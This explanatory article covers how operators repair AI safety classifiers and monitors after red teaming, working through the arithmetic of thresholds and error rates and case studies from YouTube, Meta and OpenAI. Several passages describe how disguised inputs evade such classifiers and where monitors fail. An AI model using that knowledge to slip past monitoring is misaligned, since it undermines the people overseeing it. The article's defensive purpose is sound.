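# Moving thresholds, retraining or adding layers: how AI safety classifiers are repaired after red teaming

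## How a safety classifier decides, and three ways to repair it

A safety classifier is a model that scores a request, an answer or a whole exchange for harm and triggers an action when the score is high. Companies run these classifiers beside chatbots and coding agents because they cannot count on the main model to refuse every harmful request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), who built detectors of cyberattack requests for Google's Gemini models, judge in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current ways of training a model to refuse are not robust enough. Classifiers have gaps too, and the usual way to find them is red teaming, in which experts or automated tools attack the system and record which harmful inputs get through. An input written so that the classifier does not flag it is called an evasion.

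After testers find a way to evade the classifier, the operator can lower the score at which it fires, retrain it on examples it missed, or add another detector. The operator can also combine these repairs. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, describe a system for biology questions that uses every prompt that beats the defences to add a filtering rule or change a threshold, and also to train the model that answers. The repairs differ a good deal in what they can achieve and in how many harmless users they block, and most of the difference follows from simple arithmetic.

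### From input to action

A classifier's input limits what it can detect. An input classifier scores the request before the main model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer, often while the model is still producing it. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, has one of each. Some answers look harmless without the question, so in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. A probe is a small model trained on the main model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a conversation, rather than on text. The main model computes these anyway, so running a probe adds almost no computation.

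Whatever goes in, a number comes out: the score s(x) of an item x. The operator picks a threshold t, and the rule is

fire if s(x) ≥ t.

A threshold t of 0.5 is often a poor choice, though it is conventional because scores often run from 0 to 1 and look like probabilities. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers in Southeast Asian languages, found that two widely used models best balanced caught harm against false alarms at a threshold of around 0.1. A detector can also have two thresholds. In one design that Kramár and colleagues tested, a request passes if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and counts as an attack if it is above the upper one, and a full language model decides the cases in between.

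When a classifier fires, the system may refuse the request or use a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an announcement about the Claude Fable 5 model, describes sending blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. The system may also escalate the item to a better classifier that takes more compute to run, send it to a human reviewer, or only log it. People often use the word "monitor" for a detector that follows a system's traffic, in real time or afterwards, and may block, escalate or merely report.

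The harm done by a false positive, a harmless item that the classifier flags, depends heavily on what the system does next. A refusal leaves the user without an answer, and a fallback gives them a lower-quality one. An escalation uses a little more computing, and the user never notices if the next classifier gets it right. This is why the low-compute first stage in Cunningham and colleagues' system could pass about 10% of all traffic to the second stage. A human review takes a person several minutes. A system can use one score for several of these actions by setting a different threshold for each. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026), a paper from the network company Cisco, gives the example of a system that blocks at a threshold where 0.1% of harmless items would be flagged, raises an alert at 1% and escalates at 10%.

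Moving a threshold may change only some kinds of decision. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents that can run an action, ask a human or refuse. Its threshold sets only the boundary between running and asking, so moving it doesn't change the share of forbidden actions the guard refuses.

### Counting the errors

A hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its base rate, the share of all exchanges that are harmful, is 1 in 10,000. Its classifier flags 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges and misses 10, so its recall, the share of harmful exchanges it flags, is 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges it flags, is 0.1%, which produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. The classifier therefore flags about 1,090 exchanges a day, of which 90 are harmful. Its precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, is about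 8%.

That looks like a bad classifier, and it is quite a good one. Precision depends on the traffic as much as on the detector. Writing π for the base rate and FPR for the false-positive rate,

precision = π·recall / (π·recall + (1 − π)·FPR).

If 1,000 of the million exchanges were harmful instead of 100, the same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of about 47%. If 10 were harmful, its precision would be less than 1%.

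*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives an earlier example from computer security, a hypothetical small installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every trace would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If recall dropped to 70% at the same false-alarm rate, precision would fall only to about 58%. Precision in this example therefore depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on recall. Axelsson also suspected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore all of them.

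Detecting hijacked AI agents poses the same problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) scored recorded sessions of agents that work through tools such as e-mail and payment services. An alert sent the session to an analyst. They set the threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. If 2% of sessions were attacks, their detector's precision would be 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. By the formula, those figures imply a false-positive rate of roughly a quarter of the recall, which is tolerable when half of the test items are attacks but far too high when only one in fifty is. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, the test sets that mixed attacks with ordinary sessions contained between 16% and 86% attacks or anomalies.

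A classifier's precision depends on how common harmful prompts are, as a test by Meng and Zhang illustrates. They ran 30 harmful and 30 safe prompts through their guard at three levels of strictness. The middle level caught 60% of the harmful prompts and flagged 6.7% of the safe ones, for a precision of 0.900. The strictest level caught 73% and flagged 43%. If the middle level had the same rates on the invented service, where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct. Sixty prompts are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but no plausible error in them would bring precision on the service close to 0.900.

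Recall and the false-positive rate are better properties to quote because they do not depend on the base rate, but they still depend on which harmful and harmless items the tester used. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 85% of one collection of violations but only 54% of a collection of attacks planted in material that agents read, while wrongly blocking about the same share of harmless items (9% and 10%). Meta trained the classifier to detect harmful content, which an instruction to misuse a tool need not contain. On the harmless side, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of one pool of real chatbot prompts, and at the same thresholds they flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another. A false-positive rate always applies to particular traffic, and an operator has to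 estimate it from samples.

### The curve and the choice of a point on it

Lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag more items, both harmful and harmless, so recall and the false-positive rate each rise or stay the same. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which radar engineers developed during the Second World War. The curve runs from the corner where the classifier flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal between the two, while a good classifier's curve rises steeply on the left because it catches most harmful items and flags few harmless ones. The operating point is the pair of error rates at the threshold in use.

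A common summary of the curve is the area under it, AUROC, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Neither the curve nor the area depends on the base rate, so the detector of Abbasi and colleagues could have a respectable AUROC of 0.879 even though nearly all its alerts were false. AUROC also averages over thresholds that no operator would use. For a service that can tolerate blocking one harmless exchange in a thousand, only a thin strip at the left edge of the graph matters.

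Where on the curve should the threshold sit? Overall accuracy is no guide: in the invented service, a classifier that never fired would be right 99.99% of the time. One answer puts a price on each type of error. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, write the expected cost per item in a form equivalent to

π·c_miss·(1 − recall) + (1 − π)·c_fp·FPR,

where c_miss is the cost of a missed harmful item and c_fp the cost of a false positive. The left-hand term is the harm that slips through and the right-hand term is the disruption to everyone else. It follows that moving from one operating point to another pays only if the gain in recall, multiplied by π·c_miss, exceeds the rise in the false-positive rate, multiplied by (1 − π)·c_fp. Provost and Fawcett draw this on the ROC graph as a family of parallel lines, each joining points of equal cost. Their slope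 is (1 − π)·c_fp divided by π·c_miss, and the best threshold is where the curve touches the highest of the lines. When harm is rare the lines are steep and push the best point to the left, towards few false alarms. When misses are very expensive the lines flatten and the best point moves right.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose their thresholds in nearly this way. They minimised a weighted sum of error rates in which the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as the miss rate, because attacks are rare. The false-alarm rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks counted less than half as much as the miss rate. The ten-to-one weighting is less lenient towards attackers than it sounds, because it applies to rates and harmless exchanges far outnumber harmful ones. In the invented service, with 9,999 harmless exchanges for each harmful one, it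 would treat one miss as equal to about 1,000 false alarms.

Hardly anyone can put a defensible figure on c_miss when the harm is help with a weapon or a cyberattack. This is probably why operators more often cap the false-positive rate and take the highest recall available within that cap, an approach statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson criterion. Meng and Zhang set their thresholds this way, minimising successful attacks under a cap on the false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues set several of theirs so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. *Gate AI* (2026) caps the rate at 1% on the grounds that, above roughly this level, users complain of alert fatigue and start to ignore or bypass the detector. At a million harmless exchanges a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 false alarms. A cap limits this disruption, but it does not show whether accepting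 the last few false alarms stops enough additional attacks to justify them.

Developers can also choose a large false-positive budget. For Fable 5, Anthropic set its cyber classifiers to fire on a band of requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones would pass. In the formula, this amounts to treating c_miss as very large.

### What a threshold cannot do

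All of these choices pick a point on the existing ROC curve, and changing the threshold cannot improve the curve itself. Rescaling the scores cannot improve it either, as long as the rescaling preserves their order. If we replace every score s(x) with h(s(x)), where h is strictly increasing, then h(s(x)) ≥ h(t) exactly when s(x) ≥ t. Every threshold on the old scale therefore has a counterpart on the new scale that flags the same items, so the ROC curve is identical. *proxymate* (2026) proves the corresponding result for AUROC, which depends only on which of two items scores higher, and concludes that the remedy for scores that separate the classes badly is retraining, new features or a different model.

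(The argument concerns one rescaling for all items. An operator who sets different thresholds for, say, different languages is using information that the score did not contain, and that can change the overall curve.)

Recalibration changes the threshold, or the mapping from scores to error rates, without changing what the classifier has learned. It is the right repair when the classifier ranks prompts well but the threshold is in the wrong place. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes whose underlying language model had changed while the probe and its threshold stayed the same. If the update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking does not change, but many harmless prompts now exceed the old threshold. In their worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC, a measure of ranking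 quality, moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases they measured. Setting new thresholds on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target.

An evasion gives harmful items the scores of harmless ones, even though the threshold is where the operator meant it to be. The rule s(x) ≥ t uses only the score, so any t low enough to catch a disguised item also flags every harmless item that scores at least as high. If the scores of disguised items are distributed exactly like those of harmless traffic, the ROC curve for that attack is the diagonal, and the operator would have to block 90% of harmless traffic to catch 90% of the attack. Real disguises are usually less perfect, and whether lowering the threshold is a sensible repair depends on how much the two sets of scores still differ.

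### One disguise, three repairs

Testers of the invented service find a disguise that scores low. In the worst case, all 100 of the day's harmful exchanges now use it, and the classifier catches only 10 of them at the old threshold. It still raises about 1,000 false alarms, because nothing has changed for harmless users.

The operator first lowers the threshold until the classifier catches 90% of the disguised items, but this raises the false-positive rate to 5%, or about 50,000 false alarms a day. Alternatively, the operator retrains the classifier on examples of the disguise, and the new version catches 90% at a false-positive rate of 0.2%, or about 2,000 false alarms a day. A third option is to keep the lowered threshold and add a second classifier as another layer to review the roughly 50,000 exchanges the first one flags. An exchange then counts as flagged only if both classifiers flag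 it. If the second classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless exchanges it reviews, about 500 false alarms a day remain. If it correctly flags 95% of the harmful ones, recall is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%.

The table compares these outcomes using invented figures and others calculated from them. The last two columns give the result of the cost formula for a day's traffic, in units of one false alarm, if a miss is 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

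| Situation | Recall | False alarms a day | Precision | Daily cost, miss = 100 | Daily cost, miss = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disguise | 90% | 1,000 | 8% | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| Disguise in use, no repair | 10% | 1,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 91,000 |
| Lowered threshold | 90% | 50,000 | 0.2% | 51,000 | 60,000 |
| Retrained classifier | 90% | 2,000 | 4% | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Lowered threshold and second classifier | 85.5% | 500 | 15% | 1,950 | 15,000 |

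If a miss is only 100 times as bad as a false alarm, lowering the threshold is worse than doing nothing. It catches 80 more harmful exchanges a day but raises 49,000 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only when a miss is more than about 610 times as bad. Retraining catches 4.5 more harmful exchanges a day than the added layer but raises 1,500 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only when a miss is more than about 333 times as bad as a false alarm. These figures don't include the cost of retraining or of running the second classifier.

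The bad result for the lowered threshold depends on the assumption that the scores of disguised items overlap heavily with those of harmless traffic. If the disguised items had scored just under the old threshold, above nearly all harmless ones, lowering the threshold slightly would have caught them with a false positive rate of perhaps 0.2% or 0.3%. That would have been the best repair, since an operator can make it in minutes. Testers can check whether the scores overlap by looking at the scores of their successful attacks.

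Retraining changes s(x) itself, so it can produce a new curve. The good result in the example depends on the input containing something that distinguishes a disguised harmful request from a harmless one, and on the classifier being able to learn it from the available training examples. If the difference appears only in the answer, retraining an input classifier won't help, and the operator has to change what the classifier takes in. The false-positive rate in the example also doubles, from 0.1% to 0.2%, because some harmless requests are likely to resemble the disguised ones. Something similar happened with Fable 5, where the classifier Anthropic trained to block one reported bypass did so in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging.

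A retrained classifier also needs a new threshold, because its scores are on a different scale and the old cut-off can mean something quite different. At every release, Berlin refits a map from raw scores to false-positive rates, so that a calibrated score of 0.5 always corresponds to flagging 0.1% of harmless traffic. He treats whether the new version detects more as a separate question, which requires comparing the versions' recall at the same false-positive rate. An operator who retrains but keeps the old threshold t has in effect changed both the classifier and the threshold, and will not know which change caused the result.

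The 90% recall also depends on future attackers using the disguise in the training examples. An adaptive attacker, someone who changes method in response to each change in the defence, will look for another one. The retrained classifier's recall against the next attack is unknown, because the 90% applies only to the attack that testers found.

The added layer's low number of false alarms depends on how the second classifier handles the 50,000 harmless exchanges that reach it, and it is easy to be too optimistic about both of that classifier's rates. These exchanges are the harmless ones that most resemble disguised attacks. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary traffic may well flag 10% of them, which would leave 5,000 false alarms instead of 500. The 95% rate for harmful exchanges assumes that the disguise does not fool both classifiers, and how often they miss the same attacks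 has to be measured. If the second classifier kept only half of the harmful exchanges it received, overall recall would fall to 45%. Overall recall cannot rise above the 90% that the first stage passes on. Provost and Fawcett's general test for any such addition is to plot its operating point with those of the classifiers already available. If the point does not push out the upper-left boundary of the set, the new arrangement is not the best choice under any combination of costs and base rates.

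This arrangement, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and a better one judges only the suspicious items, is called a cascade. It makes a lower threshold practical. Refusing 50,000 exchanges a day would drive users away, but if they are escalated instead, the second classifier processes 5% of traffic and about 500 harmless exchanges a day end in a refusal. An operator can also combine layers so that an item is flagged if either detector fires. That raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so each detector needs a stricter threshold than it would have alone.

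Every row after the first also applies only if all the harmful traffic uses the disguise. If only 10 of the 100 harmful exchanges did, the unrepaired classifier would still catch about 82 of the 100. Lowering the threshold would then catch eight more disguised exchanges a day, plus a few more undisguised ones, with the same 49,000 extra false alarms.

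## Thresholds in platform moderation: YouTube, Meta and an OpenAI image classifier

Unlike the operator of the invented service, video and social media companies seldom know their classifiers' error rates before they choose a repair. They have to infer those rates from counts of what they removed and what they later restored. YouTube lowered the confidence score required for removal in 2020 because it had too few reviewers, and Meta raised its own in 2025 after concluding that its filters were removing too many harmless posts. Neither company was responding to red teaming, but both published figures afterwards.

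### YouTube in 2020: removal without a reviewer

According to *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, YouTube's own account, its classifiers normally send potentially harmful videos to human reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. This is a cascade with people as its second stage, and the software can flag freely because reviewers correct its false alarms. When the pandemic kept reviewers at home, YouTube let the software remove videos that nobody had checked, knowing that some of them would be harmless. It could have cut the flow of flagged videos to what the remaining staff could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online.

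YouTube could now remove a video for a score that would previously have put it in a queue. This effectively lowered the threshold for removal, even if nobody changed a number in the classifier. YouTube also deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. Removals in those areas more than tripled and included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June 2020, and software first detected 95% of them, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). The appeal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The last row of the table is calculated from the other rows.

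| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | roughly half as many | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | about 0.7% | 1.4% |

YouTube gained mostly speed. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said that 44% of the removed videos had no views when they were taken down and more than 70% had fewer than ten, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's Chinese-language article *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重*. Human reviewers working through a backlog could hardly have matched that speed. However, the view counts include both correct and mistaken removals, so a harmless video removed before anyone saw it also improves the figures.

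YouTube also reduced the harm from each mistake. It mostly stopped issuing strikes, which are formal warnings that count towards penalties on a channel, for removals that no human had reviewed, except where it was very confident. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* notes that YouTube removed roughly two million channels in both quarters, which is consistent with the extra video removals rarely leading to harsher penalties. It makes sense to soften the action a classifier triggers when lowering its threshold, because the operator will make more mistakes.

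### Appeals as a measure of false positives

Half of the appeals against YouTube's removals succeeded, and 1.4% of the removed videos were reinstated, but both figures are probably far from YouTube's error rate.

Let q be the share of removals that were mistaken. Let a_w be the share of wrongly removed videos whose owners appealed, and a_r the same share for rightly removed ones. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, then

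reinstated / removed = q·a_w

reinstated / appealed = q·a_w / (q·a_w + (1 − q)·a_r).

The left-hand sides are 1.4% and 50%, but there are three unknowns, so the equations do not determine q. If every wronged uploader appealed, q is 1.4%. If wronged uploaders were no more likely to appeal than anyone else, q is 50%. An error share of 10% fits equally well if about 14% of the wronged uploaders and 1.6% of the others appealed. Appeals therefore give only a minimum number of mistakes, and any higher estimate depends on a guess about who appeals.

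The change between the quarters is more informative than the figures for either quarter alone. Uploaders appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters, so appeals doubled because removals did. The success rate of appeals also doubled. If uploaders were equally willing to appeal in both quarters, the mistaken share of removals doubled and the number of mistakes roughly quadrupled. The real increase may have been larger, because an uploader who receives no strike has less reason to appeal. Comparisons over longer periods are even less reliable. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that in June 2020 the company stopped counting appeals against other actions, such as age restrictions, and corrected some earlier reinstatement figures.

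Even an exact value of q would not give the false-positive rate, which also depends on the number of harmless uploads. Appeals contain no information about misses, since nobody appeals against a harmful video staying up. The doubling of YouTube's removals shows that broader filtering caught more, but not what share of the harmful videos it caught or whether uploaders who disguised their material succeeded less often than before. A company can estimate q directly by having reviewers recheck a random sample of removals, and misses by having them check a random sample of what stayed online.

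By September 2020 YouTube was planning to raise the share of human review again, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center, which cites the *Financial Times*. This required only reviewers, not a new model. It could not fully undo the harm to uploaders, because reinstated videos had already lost their first days or weeks online, and wrongly removed videos were unlikely to return if their owners never appealed. Some of the difficulty also could not be fixed by moving a threshold. Claire Wardle, a co-founder of First Draft, a non-profit that worked on misinformation, told the *Financial Times* that software had become good at recognising violent or pornographic images but still struggled with material such as a rambling three-hour video about a conspiracy theory. If the classifier's score is a poor indicator of whether such a video breaks the rules, any threshold will remove either too many of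 these videos or too few.

### Meta in 2025: asking for more confidence

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a direct estimate of q. In December 2024 Meta removed millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. This corresponds to a precision of 80% to 90%, which would be excellent for a detector of rare attacks. But with millions of removals a day, it still means 100,000 to 200,000 mistakes for every million.

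Meta's chief executive announced the change on 7 January 2025. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) presented it as a return to the company's roots in free expression and complained that governments and established media had pushed for ever more censorship. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*, he said that the filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. He acknowledged the trade-off that Meta would catch less of the harmful material but remove fewer innocent people's posts. Raising the confidence threshold in this way moves a classifier to the left along its ROC curve.

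Had Meta done only that, its later figures would be a good test of raising a threshold. It made several other changes at about the same time:

- For less severe violations, it would act only when a user reported the post, while its software went on searching for illegal and high-severity material. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists this separately from the demand for higher confidence.
- It would more often require several reviewers to agree before a removal, which adds a layer.
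- It audited its automated systems, turned off those that made too many mistakes while it worked on them, and gave other classifiers additional signals. Extra signals change what a classifier can distinguish, so they can improve the curve itself.
- It rewrote some of the rules, including those on hate speech, and so changed which posts counted as violations at all.

For the first quarter of 2025, Meta reported that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States since the previous quarter. Prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to violating material, stayed about the same for most types of violation. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a burst of sharing in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta called this increase small. It amounted to two or three more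 views in every 10,000, or a rise of roughly 30% to 50%. Meta attributed it partly to more sharing of such content and partly to its continuing work to reduce mistakes. The second cause is the trade-off that Zuckerberg had described.

The published figures do not show how much of the halving came from the thresholds, because a count of mistakes falls whenever a company removes less. Suppose that a filter removes 1,000 posts a day, 150 of them by mistake. If Meta switched the filter off for a random half of posts, the mistakes would halve to 75, but precision would still be 85% and 425 more harmful posts a day would stay up. If Meta instead raised the threshold so that the filter removed 900 posts, 75 of them by mistake, precision would rise to about 92% and only 25 more harmful posts a day would stay up. Meta reported that it acted on less content in a range of policy areas, and that a smaller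 share of that content came down before a user had reported it. Appeals and restored posts also fell, but fewer removals would reduce both in any case.

The stable prevalence is also hard to interpret, because prevalence counts only views of content that breaks the current rules. When a company permits a kind of post it used to forbid, views of those posts no longer count, so prevalence can stay flat even if views of content that broke the old rules increase. The figures also cover different places, since Meta reported the reduction in mistakes for the United States but did not limit the Facebook prevalence figures to that country. A cleaner test would keep the old rules, raise the threshold for a random part of the traffic, and have reviewers label samples from that part and from the rest.

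Critics mostly attacked the parts of the package that had little to do with thresholds. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence. It also objected that Meta had not properly explained the changes to users, and that the new hate speech rules applied worldwide immediately while other major changes at first affected only American users. The 97% is a forecast of how many policy areas might lose enforcement, not of how much more harmful content people would see. One quarter of nearly flat prevalence, measured under the new rules, does little to confirm or refute it. The objection to relying on user reports is stronger, because someone has to see a bad post before anyone can report it, so such a policy gives up the zero-view removals that YouTube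 makes.

The digital rights group EFF was more welcoming. It was encouraged that Meta recognised how many mistakes automated flagging had caused, mentioned reports that some of these had suppressed LGBTQ+ content, and hoped Meta would apply the lighter rules evenly and not only to contested American political topics. Techdirt read the announcement as a tacit admission that Meta's AI could not manage nuanced moderation at scale. That seems fair for the lesser violations, because with a filter that separated insults from banter well, Meta would have faced a less stark choice between removing harmless posts and missing violations, and would have gained less from making the filter less sensitive.

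Meta kept using software to search for the most serious material, and for teenagers it also continued to proactively hide some milder kinds, such as bullying. This is broadly consistent with the cost formula, which allows more false alarms where a miss does more damage. Meta could not have done this with a single threshold for the whole platform.

### OpenAI's image classifier: a better score and an uneven one

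Platforms cannot wait for users to complain about child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Companies usually begin with hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified. New images match no fingerprint, so a classifier has to estimate from the image itself whether it is abusive. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card for such a classifier, a document that describes how a model works and how well it performs. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST makes free safety software and connected the classifier to its own review tool, so its comments come from a partner in the release.

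OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, and that a flagged image was about twice as likely to be abusive, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The second estimate follows from the first. If the old tool flagged 100 images and the new one flags 52, with the same number of abusive images among them, the share of flagged images that are abusive rises by a factor of 100/52, or about 1.92.

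The new classifier is still a real improvement, of a kind that YouTube and Meta could not get by moving a threshold. Raising the old tool's threshold until it flagged 48% fewer images would very likely have missed some of the abusive ones. The new classifier finds as many abusive images with fewer false alarms, so its operating point lies above the old tool's curve. False alarms also fall by more than 48%, because the entire reduction comes from harmless images. If 10 of the old tool's 100 flags were correct, false alarms would fall from 90 to 42. If 40 were correct, they would fall from 60 to 12.

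The model card reports offline and online evaluations separately. An offline evaluation uses a stored set of labelled images, and an online one uses live traffic. ROOST says the card explains why precision on the first can look very different from precision on the second. The reason is the base rate, as in the invented service. In terms of odds, the earlier formula for precision becomes:

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] · [recall / FPR].

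The first factor on the right depends on the traffic, and the second depends on the classifier and its threshold. An operator who estimates the review workload from offline precision could therefore hire far too few reviewers.

Services can differ from each other in the same way. Newsroom America gives results from three early partners. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings and animations. These figures can't be used to rank the partners, because they measure precision at a strict setting, the rate of one penalty, and recall on one type of image. Even if 72% and 25% both measured precision at the same threshold, a base rate about eight times as high at fal would be enough to explain the gap. So each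 service has to label a sample of its own flags before it settles on a threshold.

When OpenAI's CSAM classifier flags content, the next step is human review rather than removal. OpenAI gives access only to approved organisations. ROOST explains that an applicant must already be able to have people check what the classifier flags and to pass reports on to the American clearing house for such material, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The center also helped OpenAI train and evaluate the model. Because human review always follows, the threshold mainly determines how much content reviewers have to examine, and how much of this material they view unnecessarily.

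The card shows lower recall for abusive images tagged as showing Black children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of these images, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. The classifier therefore missed these images at two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that this comparison depends on the test set resembling reality, and that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance. They praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect similar gaps in other companies' classifiers, which have no published model cards. ROOST also mentions weaker results for images of the youngest children and says that OpenAI had not yet tested the classifier on video.

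As with disguised requests, lowering the threshold would catch the missed images without too many false positives only if those images score just below the current threshold. If they score like ordinary photographs, the classifier needs better training examples.

### Where the training examples come from

Examples of rare harms are hard to collect, a problem OpenAI had worked on for text several years earlier. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company built the classifier behind its public moderation service. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. Annotators labelling prompts at random would have to read nearly 600,000 to find 100 hateful threats.

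Markov and colleagues therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help determine which items people label next. They drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored every item. They chose some items for labelling at random, so that part of the data still resembled real traffic. They took others from the items that scored above a threshold, which were likely to be harmful. The rest had scores closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain. After annotators labelled the selection, the team retrained the classifier and repeated the process. For rare categories, the method found up to 22 times as many harmful examples as random sampling, and performance improved by up to a factor of ten.

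The loop rarely finds evasions that the classifier confidently scores as harmless, because their scores are neither above the threshold nor near 0.5. Only the random sample can pick them up, and at these base rates it almost never will. Red teaming can find some of these evasions because testers look for confident mistakes on purpose. Markov and colleagues used human testers together with software that searched for phrases the model relied on too heavily, then wrote or generated new training examples to correct each weakness.

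One such weakness produced false positives. Earlier versions of the classifier gave the phrase "black women" alone a high score for hate, because they had learned to associate mentions of a group with abuse of it. Raising the threshold would have let real abuse through along with the harmless phrase. Instead, the team built sentences from templates, filling the same slot with either a group of people or an object such as a blanket, so the model had to learn that neither an insulting adjective nor the name of a group is hateful by itself. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised the area under the precision–recall curve for hateful content, a measure of ranking quality that suits rare categories, from 0.417 to 0.551. Recalibration could not have achieved this, because it does not improve how the scores rank content.

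Performance fell when the team added a large volume of machine-generated examples with automatic labels, twice the size of the existing training set. Human labels also contained errors. To find them, the team periodically split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. Auditors then checked a portion of the items where a model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of that portion was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the disputed items. This process takes people and time, whereas YouTube's change of course in 2020 took effect within a quarter.

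OpenAI has since made some repairs faster with Safety Reasoner, a language model that reads a written policy and decides whether an item breaks it. OpenAI says that it can update the policy in less time than retraining a classifier would take, and that it often launches a product with a strict policy and adjusts it as it learns more about the risks. This is fast, like moving a threshold, but a new policy can also draw distinctions that no cut-off on an old score could. Safety reasoning uses a lot of computing, up to 16% of the total in some launches. OpenAI also runs smaller, faster classifiers first, to decide which content Safety Reasoner should read. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, which covers a related model that OpenAI released for others to use, says that a dedicated trained classifier may still do better on complex risks.

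## Resetting thresholds when traffic or the model changes

A threshold is right only for the traffic and model the operator used to set it. When users start asking for different things, or a new release of the classifier spreads its scores differently, the same threshold may flag many more harmless items than before or miss many more harmful ones. Resetting it is quick and requires no knowledge of attacks, but the operator has to notice that the threshold is out of date and collect enough harmless examples to set a new one.

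### Setting a threshold from harmless examples

Suppose an operator has stored the scores of n harmless exchanges. If the next harmless exchange comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is higher than the k-th highest stored score is therefore k/(n + 1), whatever the distribution of scores. With 999 stored scores, a threshold just above the highest has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of flagging a new harmless exchange. Statisticians call this approach conformal prediction.

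The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old and new exchanges are equally likely to have come in any order. It fails once new harmless traffic differs systematically from the stored sample.

The 1 in 1,000 is also an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. If a sample happens to contain no high-scoring harmless exchanges, the threshold ends up too low. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter alternative, in which the error target must hold for all but a small share δ of possible samples. This suits cases where a single violation would be very serious, but it makes the threshold more conservative and usually requires a larger sample.

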